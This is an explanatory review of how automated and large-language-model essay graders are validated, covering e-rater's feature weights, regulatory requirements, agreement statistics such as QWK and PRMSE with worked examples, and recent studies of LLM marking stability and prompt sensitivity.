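E-rater computes a score by putting each feature on a common scale, taking a weighted average, and rescaling the result so that its mean and spread match those of a human rater's scores. Suppose organisation has a weight of 25%, and the standard deviation across pupils is 0.5 for the weighted average and 1.3 for the human scores. A pupil who moves up one standard deviation on organisation alone gains 0.25 on the weighted average. That is half of the average's standard deviation, so the pupil's score rises by half of 1.3, or 0.65 points on the six-point scale.

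When Attali and Burstein set feature weights by regression on human scores, organisation accounted for more than 20% of the total weight on average and development for more than 10%, while no other feature reached 10%. The two vocabulary comparisons, the only features that depend on the topic, together accounted for 15%. Even on the GMAT's argument task, where content should matter a great deal, the other eight features accounted for over 70%.

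They also tried leaving out the two topic features, and agreement with a human rater stayed about the same. They concluded that once a program measures structure well, the particular words add little. The result weakens agreement as evidence that a score covers content, though their conclusion may hold for prediction. Agreement could have stayed the same because pupils who organise their essays well probably tend to use sources well too, or because the raters may have paid little attention to content themselves. The GMAT argument task was also the only program where the machine and a rater agreed less than two raters did, which is at least consistent with a gap in content.

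This design has the advantage that experts can set the weights themselves instead of using those from the regression. Attali and Burstein found that a fixed set of weights did about as well as weights fitted to each testing program. Later, *Construct Validity of e-rater in Scoring TOEFL Essays* (Attali, 2007) reported that equal weights kept the score's high reliability and significantly reduced its correlation with essay length. So a panel that thinks length counts for too much can change the weights to reduce its influence. But the panel can't give weight to answering opposing arguments, because no feature measures that.

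ETS's own researchers have acknowledged the gap. Deane and colleagues stated in 2013 that automated scoring systems do not explicitly evaluate whether reasoning is valid, evidence is strong or information is accurate (quoted in Aull, 2024, *Implications of Automated Scoring of Writing*). In 2024, Dorsey and colleagues went further, calling it generally accepted that scoring engines typically evaluate "only a small fraction" of the elements in a construct such as writing (quoted in Williamson). The gap matters less where a person also scores every essay, as on the GMAT at the time of the e-rater paper, as long as that person considers what the program misses.

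### Graders without a list of features

The developers of a fine-tuned or prompted grader have no such list to give the specialists. Casabianca and colleagues instead ask for documentation, including the reasons for choosing the model, the wording of the prompt and any examples in it, and how the developers selected essays for fine-tuning. They also want experts to annotate machine-scored responses at every score level.

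In a trial on three ETS tests, Casabianca and colleagues gave GPT-4 the question, the scoring rubric and the response, with no marked examples. Specialists could confirm in a few minutes that such a prompt includes all the criteria, but this would show only what the developers asked the model to do. As Williamson points out, telling a model to apply a mark scheme does not make the scheme part of the model, and an experiment is needed to find out whether a rubric in the prompt changes the scores at all.

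Using exemplars, the marked responses that illustrate each score level, comes closer to a review of content. Testing programs often have annotated exemplars for training human raters, and Casabianca and colleagues suggest comparing the model's scores and reasons with the experts' own. An exemplar can be fluent and well organised but earn only a 3 because it misreports both articles. If the grader gives it a 5, the specialists have found something the score should cover but doesn't. A correct 3 is weaker evidence, since a grader can score one essay correctly for the wrong reason, and a set of exemplars contains few essays of each difficult kind.

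Developers also try to show that the training essays represent the pupils who will take the test. Casabianca and colleagues give the example of a test for learners of English whose developers fine-tune a model only on essays by Spanish speakers and so risk bias against everyone else. But content validity usually refers to how well the tasks and scoring cover a domain of skill, and a grader trained on essays from a representative sample of pupils can still learn only part of that skill.

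Suppose a state collects a representative sample of 2,000 essays about buses, and half of them report the source articles accurately. Accuracy and fluency tend to go together, so 900 of the accurate essays are fluent and 900 of the inaccurate ones are clumsy. A grader that detects only fluency would correctly sort 1,800 essays, or 90%, by accuracy. Collecting another 20,000 essays in the same way would not change that percentage. Only the 200 essays that are fluent but inaccurate, or clumsy but accurate, can show which of the two skills a grader is detecting. A developer who wanted the grader to learn accuracy would collect far more of these than pupils normally write, which would make the sample less representative.

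The concept bottleneck model, a design that Williamson describes, can give the experts something like a feature list again. It trains a neural network to predict concepts that people understand, then calculates the score from those predictions. For the bus essay, the concepts might include "reports the articles correctly" and "answers an objection". The experts could compare the list with the rubric as they would for e-rater. They would still have to check that each prediction is accurate, because a network can learn to output "answers an objection" whenever the word "however" appears.

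Simply adding features to a language model's input offers less assurance. Casabianca and colleagues consider fine-tuning a model on essays, each paired with the values of, say, ten writing features. They think this might improve coverage of the construct, but nobody would know whether or how the model used the values. They suggest comparing scores with and without the features to find out.

Ferrara and Qunbar proposed relaxing the requirement in 2022. Williamson reports that they would accept scores as valid if a significant portion of the engine's features are explainable and relevant to the construct, and if the scores are at least as accurate as human ones. Some systems could meet this standard, but it doesn't help with a prompted grader that has no identifiable features. A "significant portion" could also leave out the most important criterion. On the bus essay, for example, a grader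 could have relevant, explainable features for every criterion except accuracy.

### Ofqual's rule on admissible evidence

In England, Ofqual's Condition H5.2 requires an exam board to ensure that marking takes into account "all admissible evidence", as quoted in The INGOTs' *Regulatory Conditions*. For a written exam, that includes everything the pupil wrote within the rules.

A board can guarantee that the grader receives the complete response. Williamson argues that this is not enough for a system with an opaque component, because without further evidence nobody could tell whether it had based a particular pupil's score on only the first half of the response.

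Evidence in an essay can be lost before the model processes it. The original BERT accepts at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), or around 400 words of English, so a developer who wants it to score a 600-word essay has to split the text or cut it. Examiners can ask the developer which was done. Loss inside the model is much harder to detect. Suppose examiners delete the second half of an essay and the score stays at 4. The grader may have ignored that half, or the pupil may have repeated the first half and deserved no further credit. If the score drops to 3, the grader may have given credit for the argument in the deleted half, or it may have responded only to the shorter length. To separate these explanations, examiners need to test many essays with several kinds of alteration, and the results will still describe the grader's general behaviour more than they explain one pupil's mark.

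E-rater's published description shows that a fourth main point adds nothing to the score for organisation, and that no feature checks facts against a source. This transparency does not automatically make the grader compliant, but a board using it would at least know what it had to justify.

Human markers skip paragraphs too, especially late in the day. A board can retrain the marker or have a senior examiner mark the script again, and the senior examiner can say which paragraph the first marker missed. Running an opaque grader again does not show what it missed. Admissible evidence is only one of the obstacles in England. Williamson wrote that, as of January 2026, using AI as the sole marker would not comply with Ofqual's regulations, which call for human judgment in marking. Ofqual (2024) set out that position in its AI policy, which it updated in July 2026.

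### Tasks designed for the machine

If a grader cannot assess part of a task, the examiners can change the grader or the task. Critics worry that they will change the task, and that exams will end up testing only what machines can score.

Some experts openly recommend redesign. Casabianca and colleagues say that tasks meant for automated scoring should ideally be designed with it in mind from the start. Randy Bennett made a fuller proposal in 2004, which Williamson summarises. Experts would first define good performance and the behaviour that shows it. They would then design the tasks and the grader's features together, and specify whether each feature should raise or lower the score. This kind of redesign could improve content validity, because experts would decide what counts before any regression was run.

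For the bus essay, the examiners might replace the blank page with separate boxes for the pupil's position, two pieces of evidence and a reply to an objection. The grading program could then check the reply directly, and no pupil would lose marks because the program failed to find it. But pupils would no longer have to structure the argument themselves. If planning is part of the construct, the new task underrepresents that construct, however accurately the program scores the boxes.

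Inconsistent human scoring, not just AI grading, has created pressure to change the task. In *Validity of Automated Scoring*, an essay first published in 2003, Michael Williamson (2024) recalls that the long controversy over writing assessment began with proposals to replace essay exams with multiple-choice tests, because raters could not score essays reliably.

Cost could have a similar effect now. English exam boards rarely reuse or pre-test their questions, so they seldom have marked responses for training a grader on a particular question. Williamson expects AI marking to be more viable where similar tasks and candidates recur, because the investment in evidence pays off. A board that wants the savings therefore has a reason to keep its questions predictable. That reason is weaker with prompted graders, which need no training for each question, but it remains because a careful board would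 still want to check their marks on new questions.

All this makes it plausible, but does not establish, that boards have narrowed their tasks. To test this, researchers could take exam papers from before and after a board adopted machine scoring, remove the dates, and ask specialists to map each paper to the same syllabus. They would also need similar papers from boards that kept human marking for comparison, because curricula and fashions in testing change anyway.

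Williamson also warns that a grader can become outdated even if the task stays the same, because it learns what counts as a good answer from the marks it was trained on. If historians or teachers come to value a different kind of argument, human examiners can change with them, but the grader keeps applying the old standard until someone retrains it. Its effects on teaching could then reinforce that standard.

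### The 2012 contest and the missing construct

The choice of tasks matters in evaluating graders as well as in designing exams. Shermis and Hamner first presented their comparison of nine commercial graders in April 2012, as part of a competition sponsored by the Hewlett Foundation. The comparison used eight sets of responses, 22,029 in total, from six American states. The vendors trained their systems on 60% of the responses, and the final test used 4,343 others. Shermis and Hamner concluded that automated scoring could produce scores similar to human ones on extended writing, and newspapers reported that machines could grade essays as well as people.

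In *Critique of Mark D. Shermis and Ben Hamner*, Perelman (2024, first published in 2013) objects that their study never defined the construct of writing it was supposed to examine. In four of the eight sets, the raters had scored only whether pupils understood a text. For one of these, pupils had to describe the obstacles that the builders of the Empire State Building faced in trying to let airships dock there. The scoring notes listed the obstacles, including flammable gases and violent winds, and Perelman thought that a simple program could do well by counting key phrases. Such a program might be a reasonable start on scoring a reading test, but its success would not show whether a machine can judge writing.

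The responses in five sets were also short, averaging between about 99 and 173 words. The organisers had removed the paragraph breaks from every response, including those in the three sets of longer essays, so no grader could use paragraphing as evidence of structure.

Perelman's other main complaint is about the scores used as the standard. The study compared human raters with each other but compared machines with a "resolved" score, which in those same four sets was the higher of the two human scores. Suppose an essay deserves 3.4. Two raters might give it 3 and 3, 3 and 4, 4 and 3, or 4 and 4, and in three of those four cases the resolved score is 4. A machine can improve its results by learning to round up, while human raters marking to the rubric don't benefit this way. On one set, the two raters averaged 2.31 and 2.35, the resolved scores averaged 2.51, and the machines' averages ranged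 from 2.44 to 2.54.

Jaison Morgan, a senior manager of the project, replied to the point about length in an email that Perelman reports. He said that the team had spent three months asking every state for long essays, admitted that some sets were shorter than it wanted, and pointed out that the states classed these pieces as essays. This is a fair explanation of the sample, but a reading question doesn't become a test of writing because a state calls the answers essays. Some specialists still accepted Shermis and Hamner's conclusion. When their study appeared as a chapter in a 2013 handbook that Shermis co-edited, other contributors cited it as showing that machines could produce scores similar to human ones.

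A better defence would be that each set had its own rubric, and so its own construct, and that the contest tested only whether machines could predict scores under whatever rubric a state had used. The missing definition would then matter much less, although the problem with the resolved scores would remain. But the results would support only a claim about predicting scores on eight particular tasks, half of which were not tests of writing, and would not support the headlines about grading essays.

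## Agreement with human raters

Shermis and Hamner compared the 2012 graders by how closely their scores agreed with human scores, and this agreement is still what researchers most often report as evidence for an AI grader. Researchers calculate agreement in several ways, and the same set of scores can look excellent on one statistic and mediocre on another.

### From matching scores to QWK and PRMSE

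A table from Casabianca and colleagues makes a good worked example. It compares the scores that two AI graders, e-rater and GPT-4, gave 246 TOEFL essays on a scale from 1 to 5. The arithmetic would be the same for comparing a machine with a person. Each cell gives a percentage of the essays. E-rater gave no essay a 1.

| e-rater's score | GPT-4 gave 1 | GPT-4 gave 2 | GPT-4 gave 3 | GPT-4 gave 4 | GPT-4 gave 5 | Total |
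|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.1 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 10.6 | 19.9 | 6.1 | 0 | 39.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 22.4 | 25.6 | 1.2 | 49.6 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| Total | 3.6 | 15.1 | 43.9 | 35.8 | 1.6 | 100 |

Exact agreement is the percentage of essays that get the same score from both graders. Here it is 4.1 + 19.9 + 25.6 + 0.4 = 50%. Adjacent agreement is the percentage with scores one point apart, here 47%. Researchers often add the two and report the total, here 97%, as the percentage of essays with scores within one point.

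That figure is less impressive than it sounds because both graders gave mostly 3s and 4s. If each had kept its own mix of scores but assigned them at random, 83% of the pairs would still have been within one point, and 36% would have matched exactly.

The correlation coefficient, r, shows how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line:

r = cov(M, H) / (s_M × s_H)

M is the machine's score, H is the human's score, cov is their covariance, and s_M and s_H are their standard deviations. In the TOEFL table, r is 0.61, and it would still be 0.61 if GPT-4 had scored every essay one point higher.

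Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) corrects for chance and takes account of the size of each disagreement:

QWK = 1 − D_observed / D_chance

D_observed is the average squared difference between the two graders' scores for the same essay. D_chance is what that average would be if someone shuffled one grader's scores among the essays. A QWK of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than shuffled scores would give.

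In the table, 46.8% of the pairs differ by one point and 3.2% by two, so D_observed is 0.468 × 1² + 0.032 × 2² = 0.596. D_chance comes from the table's row and column totals. GPT-4 gave a 3 to 43.9% of essays and e-rater gave a 4 to 49.6%, so randomly shuffling the scores would produce that combination 0.439 × 0.496 = 21.8% of the time. D_chance is the sum of these chance proportions over every cell, each multiplied by its squared score difference, which is 1.297. QWK is therefore 1 − 0.596 / 1.297 = 0.54, which most researchers would call moderate.

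A little algebra shows how QWK relates to correlation:

QWK = 2 × r × s_M × s_H / (s_M² + s_H² + (mean of M − mean of H)²)

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) equals the Pearson correlation when the two graders' scores have the same mean and the same spread. Otherwise QWK is closer to zero. GPT-4 and e-rater had a correlation of 0.61 but a QWK of 0.54, mostly because GPT-4's mean score was 3.17 and e-rater's was 3.53. With equal means, QWK would have been 0.60.

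The standardised mean difference (SMD) measures that gap directly:

SMD = (mean of M − mean of H) / s

Some researchers use the standard deviation of the human scores for s, and others use the square root of the average of the two variances. By the second method, GPT-4's scores have an SMD of −0.36 / 0.76 = −0.47 from e-rater's.

All these statistics compare the machine with a particular rating, including whatever luck went into it. The proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE) compares it with the human true score, T, the average that very many qualified raters would give:

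PRMSE = 1 − (average squared difference between M and T) / (variance of T)

Nobody observes T, but researchers can estimate both parts of the fraction if two people have rated some of the essays. Suppose the average squared difference between two raters is 0.50. If their errors are independent, each rating has an error variance of half that, 0.25. Now suppose the average squared difference between the machine and a rater is 0.45, and the ratings have a variance of 1.25. Subtracting 0.25 from each leaves 0.20 and 1.00, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.20 / 1.00 = 0.80.

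### How much agreement is enough

The usual cut-offs come from the 2012 framework by Williamson, Xi and Breyer. According to McCaffrey and colleagues, it requires a QWK of at least 0.70 between the machine and a human rater, and this agreement must be less than 0.10 below that between two human raters. Testing programmes also commonly limit the SMD to 0.15 or, more strictly, 0.10.

McCaffrey and colleagues object to applying such numbers everywhere because stakes and uses differ, and because QWK and exact agreement both depend on the number of score points and how the scores are distributed. QWK tends to be lower on scales with few score points, while exact agreement tends to be higher.

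Unreliable human ratings also lower QWK, however good the machine is. Suppose two raters have a QWK of 0.50 with each other because half the variance in their ratings is random error. A machine that gave every essay its exact true score would then have a QWK of 2 × 0.5 / (1 + 0.5) = 0.67 with either rater, and would fail the 0.70 rule. PRMSE removes this problem, which is why McCaffrey and colleagues prefer it. Training still requires reasonably reliable ratings. At ETS, models trained on ratings with a QWK below 0.60 between raters were nearly always too inaccurate to use.

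They do offer two reference values for PRMSE. Above 0.95, a programme can mostly treat machine and human scores as interchangeable. Below 0.70, agreement gives very limited support to the claim that the machine measures what the rubric describes. They chose 0.70 partly because programmes often require that much reliability from human raters, and a rater's reliability equals the squared correlation between one rating and the true score. They can imagine exceptions, such as one question among many on a low-stakes test.

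When an agreement figure falls between the landmarks, a programme has to weigh how much of its case rests on agreement, how it will use the machine's score, and how much harm a distorted score could do. This flexibility is sensible, but it lets a company argue that whatever figure it obtained is good enough. McCaffrey and colleagues partly guard against that by advising everyone involved to agree on the cut-offs before seeing the results.

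### GPT-4 on three ETS tests

Casabianca and colleagues compared an early version of GPT-4 with e-rater on essays from the GRE, the TOEFL and Praxis Core, a test for people entering teacher training. Trained raters had already scored the essays. The table gives QWK for each pair.

| Test | Scale | GPT-4 and human | e-rater and human | e-rater and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRE | 1–6 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
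| Praxis Core | 1–6 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| TOEFL | 1–5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

These figures are outdated as a measure of what LLMs can do. They also compare a grader that ETS built to predict human ratings with one that had seen no marked examples. On the GRE and Praxis, GPT-4 typically scored essays one point higher than human raters did when the humans gave a 1, 2 or 3, and one point lower when they gave a 6.

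The TOEFL results show how unstable such comparisons can be. GPT-4's correlation with a human rating was 0.61 across 339 essays. For the 123 essays with two human ratings, its correlation with the second rating was 0.79, higher than the 0.70 between the two raters. Dividing the squared correlation by the raters' reliability gives a rough estimate of the squared correlation with true scores, which is 0.53 in the first case and 0.89 in the second. The same grader on the same test can therefore fall well below or well above 0.70, depending on the sample and the rating used. On Praxis, the correlation instead fell from 0.71 across 385 essays to 0.53 with the second rating of 269 essays.

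Averaging GPT-4's and e-rater's TOEFL scores raised the correlation with the second rating to 0.84. Casabianca and colleagues warned that even a correlation this high did not show that the scores agreed for appropriate reasons. They recommended keeping e-rater and judged the evidence too weak to justify using GPT-4 alone on any of these high-stakes tests.

### Sixty-five studies without an average

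*Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 65 studies from January 2022 to August 2025. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) ranged from 0.00 to 0.97, with most studies above 0.30. Correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.91, with many between 0.50 and 0.80.

Li and colleagues didn't calculate an overall average. Some studies reported QWK and others only a correlation. Some gave dozens of results for different prompts, while others gave only the best one, which makes LLMs look better than a school should expect them to perform. Many also didn't make clear how they wrote their prompts or whether they fine-tuned the model, so the synthesis can't explain why results differed.

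It also provides little evidence on current models or tests of subject knowledge. GPT-4 appeared in 32 of the studies, GPT-3.5 in 22, Claude in five and Gemini in three. Fifty-five studies used essays from language learning, a category that included American pupils writing in their first language, and only seven used essays from subjects such as physics.

### University essays

A 2026 study of university essays held the models fixed and varied the prompt and the institution. In Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan and Nottingham. The models used the British scale from 0 to 100 and saw no marked examples. Corsi and colleagues used a fifth of the assignments to choose a prompt for each model and tested it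 on the rest. This was QWK on the test assignments:

| University | Assignments | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | 106 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Manchester Metropolitan | 364 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Nottingham | 138 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.35 |

Of the models compared, GPT-5.4 agreed most closely with the human markers at Cambridge and least closely with those at the other two universities. A Cambridge department that tested the models only on its own essays would probably have chosen GPT-5.4, which would have been a poor choice for Manchester.

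Each model received 27 prompts, which differed in how much of the rubric they included, whether they told the model how common each grade was, and whether they asked for a mark directly, criterion by criterion, or after choosing a grade band. Gemini's typical error ranged from 8.6 to 11.9 marks depending on the prompt, while GPT-5.4's ranged from 8.8 to 9.5. No prompt was best for every model, and a prompt's rank at one university hardly predicted its rank at another. The samples were small, with only 27 assignments from Cambridge, so some of the inconsistency in rankings may be noise.

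Including the full rubric in the prompt helped none of the three models and increased Gemini's average error by 1.26 marks, so a specialist reviewing a prompt can't assume that the rubric makes grading more accurate.

All three models also gave marks in a narrow range. When the human marks for two assignments differed by 10, the machine marks typically differed by only 2.5 to 3. On average, they marked assignments with a human mark below 50 about 12 marks too high and first-class work (70 and above) about 12 marks too low.

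Some of this pattern would appear even if a machine gave every assignment its true score. A very high human mark probably includes some good luck, so the machine's mark would tend to be lower. If only half the variance in human marks reflected true scores, the machine's marks would differ by about 5 where human marks differed by 10. Published correlations between two British psychology markers range from 0.47 to 0.93 on compulsory courses and are lower on optional ones, so luck could explain much of the compression or very little. Corsi and colleagues couldn't measure the markers' reliability because they had only one moderated mark for each assignment.

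For the same reason, nobody can say whether the models or the markers caused the poor agreement at Manchester Metropolitan. The average error there was 3.1 marks larger than at Cambridge. Corsi and colleagues calculated that only 12% of this gap came from the two universities' different mixes of grades. The rest could come from the assignments, the students' writing or the human marking.

The 761 assignments came from just 125 students, according to the University of Cambridge. Assignments by the same student tend to share a style, so the study's margins of error, which treat each assignment as independent, are probably too narrow. The results first appeared in May in the University of Cambridge's *AI not yet good enough to mark university essays* (2026), which put agreement on the degree class at around half.

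A separate study, reported in the news in August, appears to contradict Corsi and colleagues on leniency. In *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments*, two versions of ChatGPT marked 50 undergraduate bioscience essays against seven criteria. According to Cardiff University, the researchers, based at Cardiff and Melbourne, wanted to know whether such marks could help students judge their own work. Times Higher Education reported the result under the headline *AI tends to mark students' essays higher than humans* (2026). In Corsi and colleagues' study, every model marked lower than people on average at every university, by between 0.8 and 4.2 marks.

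Both results can be right, because a model that keeps its marks near 60 will mark a strong set of essays too low and a weak set too high. Even Corsi and colleagues' models gave about three marks too many to work that people had marked in the 50s. Whether AI marks higher than humans also depends on the model. In *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (Gaggioli, Casaburi and colleagues, 2025), people gave 67 Italian master's essays an average of 26.3 out of 30, while Claude 3.5 averaged 29.1 and Mistral 25.6.

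Gaggioli and colleagues found low and statistically non-significant QWK between the models and human raters. A low QWK was almost inevitable for Claude's total scores because their standard deviation was 0.57, compared with 2.17 for the human scores. Given these standard deviations and the two means, QWK would have been only 0.19 even if Claude's scores had correlated perfectly with the human scores. The low QWK therefore doesn't show that Claude ranked the 67 essays poorly.

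### Which distortions each statistic misses

Real scores contain several kinds of error at once. *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring* (Yandi, 2026) separated them by simulation. Each artificial pupil had a known level of skill, drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The human and machine scores were each that skill level plus their own random error. Yandi could also give the machine scores a shift for everyone, a pull towards the middle, an uneven distribution or a bonus for half the pupils. Combining these with different sample sizes and amounts of error produced 216 conditions, each repeated 5,000 times.

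Yandi rounded the scores to a scale from 0 to 4. Applying the formulas above to the unrounded scores isolates the effect of each distortion:

| Machine's score | Correlation | QWK | SMD | PRMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill plus as much random error as a rater's (standard deviation 0.5) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus 0.5 for everyone | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| The same, with every score pulled 40% of the way to the middle | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.75 |
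| The same, plus 0.3 for half the pupils | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| Skill plus much more random error (standard deviation 0.95) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0 | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.80 between machine and human scores stays the same if the machine raises every score by the same amount or compresses its scores proportionally into a narrower range. The standardized mean difference (SMD) reflects the higher scores, but it can be zero even when the machine's random error is large.

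Pulling marks towards the middle lowers QWK but does not change PRMSE in this example. It removes some real differences between pupils but also shrinks the random errors, and the two effects cancel out. Corsi and colleagues found the same conflict between measures when they tried to correct Claude's marks. Adding 3.9 to every mark raised QWK from 0.39 to 0.46 and reduced the average error from 7.4 marks to 6.7. Stretching the marks to match the human spread raised QWK further, to 0.49, but increased the average error to 7.6. A university that selected its grader by QWK alone would have chosen the stretched marks, even though they were further from the human marks on average.

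The bonus for half the pupils is the most worrying case, because the machine's scores pass every usual cut-off and only separate figures for each group would reveal the bonus. QWK is above 0.70, the SMD is below 0.15 and PRMSE is just above 0.70. In Yandi's own results, adding the bonus multiplied the odds of QWK passing by about 1.1, possibly because it partly offset a downward shift in some conditions.

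Agreement within one point is the easiest test to pass. On Yandi's scale, it averaged 84% when the machine had as much random error as a rater and no general shift, and 73% with the larger error. Adding a general shift of half a point reduced it only to 71%, just above the 70% cut-off.

Yandi's pass rates for the other statistics need more caution, and the averages are a safer guide. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement corrected for chance, had nearly the same average values as QWK throughout but hardly ever passed, so the difference must come from the cut-offs. Yandi states cut-offs of 0.67 for alpha and 0.60 for QWK, but the reported pass rates fit 0.80 and 0.70 much better.

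### Why agreement cannot establish construct validity

Even PRMSE measures agreement with human raters. The human true score excludes individual raters' random errors, but it still contains any error that all the raters share.

Suppose skill at argument contributes a variance of 1.00 to the true scores on the bus essay, and a liking for polished phrasing that all the raters share contributes another 0.25, unrelated to skill. A machine that reproduced these true scores perfectly, including the effect of phrasing, would have a PRMSE of 1.00, while one that perfectly measured skill at argument alone would have a PRMSE of 1 − 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.80. Choosing by agreement would therefore favor the first machine, even though the second measures skill at argument better.

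Comparing AI graders with one another doesn't solve this, because they can share faults too. Corsi and colleagues' three models marked all above or all below the human mark on 63% of assignments, compared with the 19% expected if their errors were independent. Averaging their marks did not reliably improve on the best single model. The models agreed with one another most at Manchester Metropolitan, where they agreed least with the human markers. Corsi and colleagues conclude that the models share their errors, but some of the shared error may come from the human markers. If a marker graded an essay too generously and all three models graded it correctly, all three would be counted as too harsh.

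A machine can also agree with people for the wrong reasons. Let S be skill at argument, and suppose human true scores correlate at 0.80 with it. If the machine correlates at r_MT with the true scores, its own correlation with skill must lie in this range:

0.80 × r_MT ± √((1 − r_MT²) × (1 − 0.80²))

Even when r_MT is 0.90, a figure many developers would be pleased to report, the range is 0.46 to 0.98. The machine might measure argument far worse than people do or considerably better, and no amount of additional agreement data would show which.

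Corsi and colleagues found some sign that machine marks have a different basis from human marks. They measured 33 properties of each assignment, such as variety of vocabulary, sentence complexity and length. Human marks correlated reliably with five of them and the models' combined mark with 20. However, combining three marks reduces random noise, which makes correlations easier to detect. The machine correlations were also larger than the human ones for most properties at Cambridge and Manchester Metropolitan, but for only 14 of 33 at Nottingham. These results are suggestive, but a model that rewards good argument could show the same correlations if students who argue well also write well.

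The reliability of human ratings also limits agreement, because a machine's correlation with a single mark can't be expected to exceed the square root of the marker's reliability. With a reliability of 0.47, the lowest of the published figures for compulsory psychology courses, even a perfect machine would reach only about 0.69. Averaging four independent marks would raise that limit to about 0.88. Averaging makes the human scores a better standard, but it doesn't remove faults the markers share.

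### When two scores become exchangeable

Agreement with human raters can be good evidence of validity if the human ratings have been thoroughly validated and the machine reproduces their true scores almost exactly, because there is then little room for the two to measure different things. McCaffrey and colleagues make this case for a PRMSE above 0.95. At that level, they expect machine and human scores to have similar averages, spreads and correlations with other measures, with little opportunity for construct-irrelevant variance, construct underrepresentation or bias between groups.

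The formula for the range partly supports this reply. A PRMSE of 0.95 means a correlation of at least 0.97 with human true scores. If those scores correlate at 0.80 with skill, the machine's correlation with skill must lie between about 0.65 and 0.91. That range is much narrower than 0.46 to 0.98, and it keeps narrowing as agreement increases. At perfect agreement the reply is correct, and the machine's scores have the same validity and the same faults as the human ratings.

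But a machine with a PRMSE of 0.95 can still seriously misjudge a few essays. Suppose it scores 95% of the bus essays perfectly and the other 5% a full standard deviation too high. Its mean squared error is 0.05 of the variance, so its PRMSE is exactly 0.95. If those 5% are the fluent essays that misreport the articles, the machine may be ignoring accuracy altogether. It could equally be misjudging a small group of pupils. Examiners can look for such errors by calculating agreement on a specially collected set of difficult essays. They would also have to repeat the check once pupils knew that a machine was marking, because a kind of essay that made up 5% of the sample might become far more common.

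Few graders are close enough to 0.95 for the reply to help them. E-rater was a mature system, but in Casabianca and colleagues' data, dividing its squared correlation with a human rating by the correlation between two raters gives about 0.84 for the GRE and 0.77 for Praxis. Corsi and colleagues couldn't have calculated a PRMSE for university essays because the universities had kept only one mark for each assignment.

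## Repeated scoring, separate trait scores and correlations with other tests

Examiners can measure an AI grader's consistency without any human scores, because it can mark the same essay as many times as they like.

### Running the same grader again

A prompted grader may give an essay a different score when it grades it again, even at a temperature of zero. Casabianca and colleagues tested a fine-tuned Llama model and GPT-4 at that setting, and found that some of GPT-4's scores changed while none of Llama's did.

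In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 LLMs each score 977 Brazilian practice essays three times. The essays followed the format of the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which scores essays from 0 to 1,000. At a temperature of 0.7, a model's repeated scores for one essay had a standard deviation of about 43 points. Temperature caused between 38% and 100% of this variation, depending on the model, so examiners could remove much of it by lowering the temperature.

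*One model to score them all?* (Horbach, Mora Melanchthon and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of grader on 4,593 essays by learners of English. GPT-5 performed well overall but varied substantially from run to run.

Gaggioli and colleagues also concluded that their five models were inconsistent, but the statistic they used can be low even when scores hardly change. They ran each model three times on the 67 Italian essays and calculated Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the runs rank the essays identically. The median was below 0.30. Three runs that ranked the essays at random would average 0.33, so instability alone doesn't explain so low a figure. The probable explanation is tied scores. Claude gave nearly every essay 6 out of 6 for relevance to the theme, and its W for that criterion was 0.00 even though its scores hardly changed. To find out whether a pupil's mark would change on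 another run, researchers should count how often marks change and by how much.

### Changing the prompt or the model

Repeated runs with the same prompt don't measure how much scores depend on its wording. *Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Essay Scoring is Model-Specific* (Corsi, Marcoci and colleagues, 2026) examines the 27 prompts from the British university study more closely, using 153 of the assignments. At one university, the best combination of model and prompt had a typical error of 5.8 marks, and the worst had 10.9. Giving every assignment the average mark would have produced an error of 7.0.

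This gap overstates the effect of prompts, because the researchers picked out the extremes after seeing the results, and the best combination used Gemini while the worst used Claude. A more informative result is that different features of the prompt mattered for different models. The amount of rubric in the prompt explained 57% of the variation in Gemini's error across prompts (interval 29% to 78%). It had no detectable effect on GPT-5.4 or Claude, for which it mattered more whether the prompt asked for a mark directly or in steps. These estimates are rough, with only 27 prompts per model, but they give an examiner little reason to trust general advice on how to write a grading prompt.

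Changing the model can have a larger effect. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Brazilian essays:

| Change of model | Average change in score (out of 1,000) | Correlation with human scores, old and new |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.51, 0.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 0.51, 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.55, 0.56 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 0.47, 0.50 |
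| Llama 3.3 to Llama 4 | −71 | 0.50, 0.53 |

A school that checked only the correlation would have thought Sonnet 4.6 slightly better than 4.5. If it had switched models between two equally able year groups, the second group's average would have fallen by 133 points, about three-quarters of a standard deviation of the human scores. All the models ran on one company's platform, so changes in the platform's software may have caused some of these shifts. Sunkavalli lost access to Sonnet 4 before it could score a second collection of essays in English.

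Examiners can detect such changes by keeping a fixed set of essays and having the grader rescore them at regular intervals. Scoring centres already do this with human raters and call it trend scoring. Because the essays stay the same, a fall in their average score must come from a change in the grader. Casabianca and colleagues recommend deciding in advance how much variation is acceptable, and checking that scores are no less stable for one group of test takers than for the rest.

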